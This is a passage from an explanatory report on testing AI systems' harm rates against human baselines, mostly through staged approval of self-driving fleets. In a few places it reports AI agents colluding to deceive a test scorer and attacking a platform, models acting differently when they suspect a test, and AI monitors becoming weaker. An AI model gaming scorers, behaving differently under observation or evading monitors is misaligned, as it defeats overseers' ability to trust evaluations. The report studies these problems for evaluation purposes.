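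An absolute limit also suits harms outside the human range. Faisal describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board in July 2026 while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No employer has a record of 1,200 temporary workers doing this, so there is no human baseline for comparison.

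### When a model suspects a test

A robotaxi's crash record comes from the streets where it carries passengers, but most evidence about agents comes from tests. Test results predict real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both.

Anthropic scores how far its models' suspicion of being tested affects what they do. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, such suspicion shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

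Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of tasks when it takes a situation to be real, and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of test runs, evaluators will measure a harm rate of 1.2%. If an otherwise identical later version suspects a test in 90% of test runs, they will measure 0.3%. With a human baseline of 1%, the earlier version would fail and the later one would pass, although both would cause harm in 2% of real tasks. More test runs would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to 2%.

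An evaluator who knows how often the agent suspects a test can calculate a worst-case rate of harm in real use. If all the harm occurs in runs where the agent has no suspicion, the real rate could be the measured rate divided by the share of runs without suspicion. That is 1.75 times the measured rate if the agent suspects a test in 43% of runs, and ten times if it does so in 90%.

Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model's behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the UK AISI incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating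 harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

That seems right for a safety test. An agent that wrongly decides during a test that it is in a simulation could make the same mistake in real use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the agent may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Records from real use avoid the problem only if someone notices the harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI agent to check the actions and written reasoning of another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. An agent whose harmful actions are harder to detect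 will seem to have a better record, even if it causes just as much damage.

### Adapting dominance tests for language models

Nitsure and colleagues use their squared violation ratio to rank language models. They calculate it for each pair of models, average each model's ratios against all the others and rank the lowest average first. This produces a full ranking without anyone choosing a tolerance. In a test with 5,000 samples, the rankings largely agreed with those based on ChatGPT's scores for the same answers.

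Evaluators shouldn't use this kind of ranking to decide whether an agent is as safe as people, because the order can depend on which other agents are included. In the first worked example, System C has a ratio of 0.70 against people, and people have a ratio of 0.30 against C, so people rank as safer. If an evaluator adds two agents that are identical to C except that each causes one more minor harm per 10,000 tasks, C has a ratio of 0 against both, and its average across the three competitors falls to 0.23. The human average stays at 0.30, so C now ranks as safer than people, although neither record has changed.

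Nitsure and colleagues also describe a test that compares one model against another with a fixed tolerance, which is easier to adapt. The null hypothesis is that the violation ratio exceeds the tolerance, so the burden of proof is on the model being tested. An evaluator would replace the comparison model with the human record and reverse the sign of the harm scores. The tolerance should be close to zero. RAD makes a similar comparison during training, but uses another model as the reference.

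The statistical theory would need more work because it assumes that scores stay within fixed limits and vary smoothly, whereas an agent's harm is zero in nearly every task and jumps when something goes wrong. It would be simpler to count the harms in each severity grade and apply the minimum-t test. The samples would also have to be much larger than 5,000 if severe harm is rare.

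## Building the test into approval and monitoring

A dominance test requires a record of harm, but a regulator usually has to decide whether to approve an AI before it has one. The new rules for driverless cars avoid this problem by setting no numerical limit on harm, which leaves regulators to compare the cars with human drivers in other ways.

### How current rules compare cars with people

The international regulation on automated driving described earlier is UN Regulation No. 185. In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted it said that it relies more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

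Auditors check the safety management system, which is the manufacturer's procedures for controlling hazards from design onwards. The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case, and that countries applying the regulation recognize each other's approvals. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events.

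A parallel technical regulation has the same structure but is not binding until a country adopts it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes its requirement that a car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the regulation has no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer could include a dominance test in its safety case but doesn't have to. In October 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching method of assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

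In Britain, the transport secretary must decide whether an automated car can drive safely and legally before approving it. Ten draft principles describe the behaviour expected, and two government agencies have adapted driving examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. After approval, the secretary must publish a yearly report on how well the whole fleet meets the two aims of the Automated Vehicles Act.

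The Department for Transport infers the fleet's safety from how each vehicle behaves. As noted earlier, this doesn't work for rare failures, though a similar inference works fairly well for people. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) points out that a human driving test assumes a simple course can reveal the abilities a person will need elsewhere. A learner who stops for a cyclist will almost certainly stop for one carrying a ladder, but an AI might not, and a test drive is unlikely to include that situation.

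A 25,000-mile test has about a 2.5% chance of revealing a fault that causes a crash once in a million miles. If each of those crashes caused a serious injury, the fleet's rate of serious crashes would be about five times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The inference also leaves out harms that appear only when many cars behave the same way, such as the gridlock in San Francisco.

The yearly report could correct the inference, but at first only for common harms. Suppose 200 cars each drive 50,000 miles in a year. At rates close to the American ones, human drivers would have about 40 police-reportable crashes over those 10 million miles, but only two would involve serious injury or death. The department objects that early deployments produce too little data for a numerical target. In this example, that is true for serious crashes, but not for minor ones if a reliable human figure exists. The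 department also objects that crash figures arrive too late for the approval decision. That seems a good reason to approve a small fleet first and a large one later.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A numerical test would meet that requirement better than a safety case does, but a new car has no driving record when it goes on sale. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, and a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. For now, states can impose their own restrictions, as California did when it banned Waymo from its motorways in response to particular incidents rather than a comparison of crash rates with human drivers.

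### A staged schedule

London and Danks propose a system modelled on the approval of new drugs. A self-driving car would move from simulation and test tracks to closely monitored public roads, starting in easy conditions. They consider a record of two million accident-free miles relatively uninformative without details of where the car drove. They leave the regulatory agency to decide when a car is ready for the next stage. A dominance test could provide the criterion.

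The regulator would first fix and publish the harm scale, the human baseline, the order of dominance and the range of harms to test. This example uses the first-order rule and three levels of severity, with these human rates per million miles:

- police-reportable crashes: 4
- crashes with any injury: 1
- crashes with serious injury or death ("serious crashes"): 0.2

The first cars need approval based on simulation and track tests. In TeraSim, the simulator described earlier, each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger. For example, a driver may cause a rear-end collision after coming within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower. Such behaviour is more frequent in the simulator than on real roads, and the evaluator has to correct for the difference. If a behaviour is 1,000 times as frequent, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

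The regulator can check the simulation against the first months of real driving. If the simulation predicted 20 reportable crashes and the fleet has 35, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, since a correct prediction would be followed by 35 or more crashes less than 1 time in 500. The regulator should then also distrust the simulation's prediction for serious crashes.

Until the fleet has done enough real driving to judge its crash rate, a regulator can limit the possible damage by capping its mileage. Suppose simulation and track tests can only show that the fleet's serious crash rate is at most five times the human rate. Over 10 million miles, the fleet could be expected to cause up to ten serious crashes, compared with two for human drivers. If the regulator considers that too many, it should allow fewer miles at first.

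Imaginary betting accounts, like those of Arnold and colleagues, track each level of severity:

- An alarm account doubles with each crash, and shrinks by a factor of 2.72 for each crash human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The three alarm accounts start with a third of a unit each, and the alarm goes off if their total reaches 20.
- A passing account halves with each crash, and grows by a factor of 1.65 for each crash expected from human drivers. It starts with one unit, and the fleet passes that level when the account reaches 20.

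The fleet can grow each time it passes a level.

| Stage | Cars | Limit on total miles | Level to pass | Crashes expected from human drivers | Most crashes that pass at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 million | Police-reportable | 40 | 24 |
| 2 | 600 | 40 million | Any injury | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 200 million | Serious crash | 40 | 24 |

At 50,000 miles per car, each stage lasts about a year at most. A fleet with half the human crash rate at every level would typically pass the three levels after 5, 20 and 98 million miles. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate, which is closer to Waymo's record, would need about 2, 8 and 41 million miles.

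These figures treat the human rates as exact. If the rates are uncertain, the regulator can use a low estimate for the passing accounts and a high one for the alarm.

### How often the schedule is wrong

If the fleet is no riskier than people at any level, the chance of a false alarm over the whole schedule is at most 5%. The chance that a fleet passes all three levels without being safer than people at every one is also at most 5%. A fleet like System C is a harder case because it has half as many reportable and injury crashes as people but twice as many serious ones.

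| | By 10 million miles | By 40 million miles | By 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human rate at every level: chance of passing that stage's level | At least 84% | At least 84% | At least 84% |
| Twice the human rate of serious crashes: chance of no alarm | At most 98% | At most 66% | At most 3% |

Fleet C could therefore reach the third stage because of its good record on minor crashes. The alarm would typically go off after about 55 million miles, when the fleet had caused about 22 serious crashes and human drivers would have caused 11 over the same distance.

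The regulator could stop most such fleets before the third stage by also requiring no more than nine serious crashes in the first 40 million miles, in which human drivers would have eight. A fleet with twice the human rate would meet this condition 4% of the time, and one with half the human rate would meet it 99% of the time. But the safer fleet would have to wait until 40 million miles to expand, even if it passed the injury level at 20 million.

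Some fleets will neither pass nor set off the alarm. A fleet with 50% more serious crashes than human drivers has up to a 68% chance of driving 200 million miles without setting off the alarm, and at its third-stage size it would cause 16 extra serious crashes a year. If a fleet hasn't passed by the limit, a regulator could cut it back to 600 cars. This would also affect up to 16% of fleets that are twice as safe as human drivers, so those fleets should be able to qualify to grow again.

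Passing every level doesn't show that a fleet causes fewer deaths. If fatal crashes are a tenth as common as serious ones, the same test for deaths would take 2 billion miles, or 12.5 years with 3,200 cars. For crashes that kill many people, or faults that stop hundreds of cars at once, the regulator needs the absolute limit described earlier, which relies mostly on engineering evidence.

A limit of one such event in ten years for the whole fleet amounts to one per 100 million miles in the first stage and one per 1.6 billion miles in the third. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules. British officials also raised the possibility of new requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't arrive.

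### After a software update

A long good record can delay the detection of a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 150 million miles with half the human rate of serious crashes. Its alarm account for twice the human rate falls from a third of a unit to about a billionth. If an update then raises the fleet's rate to twice the human rate, the account must recover that loss first, so the alarm takes about 300 million more miles, or nearly two years with 3,200 cars. A new account started at the update would trigger the alarm in about four months.

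The regulator should therefore restart the alarm after each major update. But each restart brings a false-alarm risk of up to 5%, so with one restart a year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years could reach about 40%. An alarm should first lead to an investigation and a pause in expansion, not an automatic ban.

A passing result is harder to update. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever the hardware, the software or the operating area changes. If that meant discarding all earlier data, a fleet with monthly updates could never pass at the serious level, because it would drive about 13 million miles with each version and would need 30 million to pass even with no serious crashes.

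According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that regulators oversee how companies develop and change their AI, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. This approach is practical for small changes, but a company can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous version.

A compromise is to make each major version pass the reportable level again but keep the older data on serious crashes. With 3,200 cars, a version with half the human rate would usually pass again in about 11 days. Keeping the older data assumes that the update hasn't made crashes more severe, so a change to high-speed driving, for example, would need separate track and simulation tests. UN experts have left updates for future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

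### In a new city

Self-driving cars can do badly in a new city while their overall crash rate stays well below the human rate. If 5% of their miles are in that city, and they crash at twice the human rate there but half the human rate elsewhere, their overall rate is still 42.5% below the human one. The problem shows only in the city's own figures, and there is little local data at first.

Jang also used the insurance pricing model described earlier to predict crash rates in cities that a company hasn't entered. This version compares cities using data on roads, population and human crashes, and gives more weight to those that resemble the new city. The table shows its predictions for three cities, in federally reported crashes per million miles.

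| City | Most similar existing city | Predicted rate | 95% interval | Updated rate after 0 / 1 / 3 crashes in the first million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 0.65 / 0.96 / 1.76 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 0.55 / 0.99 / 2.19 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 0.30 / 0.75 / 2.13 |

The intervals are useful because they show how uncertain the predictions are before the cars arrive. Miami's upper bound is about 250 times its lower bound. But the central predictions look much too low. If they were right, all three new cities would be far safer than any of the four cities in the data, which had between 2.9 and 10.2 crashes per million miles.

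The predictions are probably too low because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. The version involved in about 99% of the crashes was estimated to multiply the rate by six. Including that effect would raise the predictions to about 4 to 7, in line with the existing cities. An insurer using the published figure for Boston could charge far too little, and a regulator using it could mistake an ordinary first million miles for a dangerous one.

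Jang also tested the approach by predicting each existing city from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that gave them all the same rate, but weighting by similarity did not improve the predictions further. Jang's simulations suggest that reliably detecting an improvement from weighting would take about twelve cities. For now, a regulator has little reason to accept that Boston will be safe because San Francisco was.

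A safer approach is to start each city at the first stage, with its own alarm and a mileage limit based on the upper end of the prediction. The fleet would have to pass the test at the reportable level using local data, but could use combined data from all cities for serious crashes. The same approach suits a software agent that moves from answering customers to managing databases, because its earlier record would be little evidence about any severe harms that only the new job makes possible.

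### Missing reports

In the schedule, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about 40 reportable crashes in its first 10 million miles. If the company left out 16 of them, the fleet would pass. An unusually high share of serious crashes among those reported can be a sign of omitted crashes, because minor ones are easier to leave out. A crash that appears in police or insurance files but not in the company's reports can also be a sign.

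An auditor can search for such crashes. If a company leaves out 10% of its crashes, a random sample of 30 crashes from outside files has a 96% chance of including at least one that the company didn't report. This check would miss crashes that nobody else recorded, so the auditor should also inspect data from a random sample of cars. The UN rules help because they require cars to store safety data in a form that authorities can retrieve.

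Some omissions result from vague definitions rather than dishonesty. British officials have pointed out that the UN definition of a "critical occurrence" contradicts itself. The European Commission wants measurable criteria, including thresholds for how much a vehicle's speed changes in a crash. Sensors can record that change, so a company would have less discretion over which crashes count.

### A baseline chosen after the results

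Anyone who knows the AI's record can look for a human baseline that it beats, and even an honest analyst could end up with a favorable one. A fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles would be 70% safer than people by Waymo's human rate for San Francisco (6.71), but 56% more dangerous by the IIHS rate (1.28).

The draft British principles describe which human drivers to use for comparison, but they don't say who chooses the data or when. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance lets manufacturers choose the method and says they should select and process data on human drivers appropriately. Because countries recognize each other's approvals, a weak baseline that one authority accepts can affect the others.

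The regulator should publish the baseline and the calculation method before the first stage begins. If an error turns up later, the regulator should correct the baseline for every company and publish the results under both versions. A company whose result depends on the correction would then have to defend it openly.

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they seem to offer a quicker way to measure rare harms. The European Commission tested two warning signs on recordings of American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The signs were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time until a collision if neither vehicle changed course. In pairs of one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance identified the crash 88% of the time and time to collision 83%.

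A warning sign might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. That is accurate enough to identify driving worth investigating, but not to predict individual crashes. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, the sign would produce about 25,000 false warnings for every crash it flagged.

False warnings matter more because near misses and crashes don't always rise and fall together. The Commission's data come from human drivers, but an AI that reacts faster can follow more closely at the same risk. An AI can also crash without any near miss, for example by driving confidently into flood water. A fleet with half as many near misses as human drivers would be no safer if each near miss was twice as likely to end in a crash.

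A regulator can check whether near misses are a good substitute for crashes at severity levels where crashes are common enough to count. If a fleet has half as many near misses as human drivers but the same number of reportable crashes, near misses are a poor guide for that fleet. Even if near misses and reportable crashes agree, the relationship may not hold for serious crashes, which often have different causes. A sudden rise in near misses is a good reason to pause an expansion, but a fall shouldn't count towards passing the test for serious crashes.
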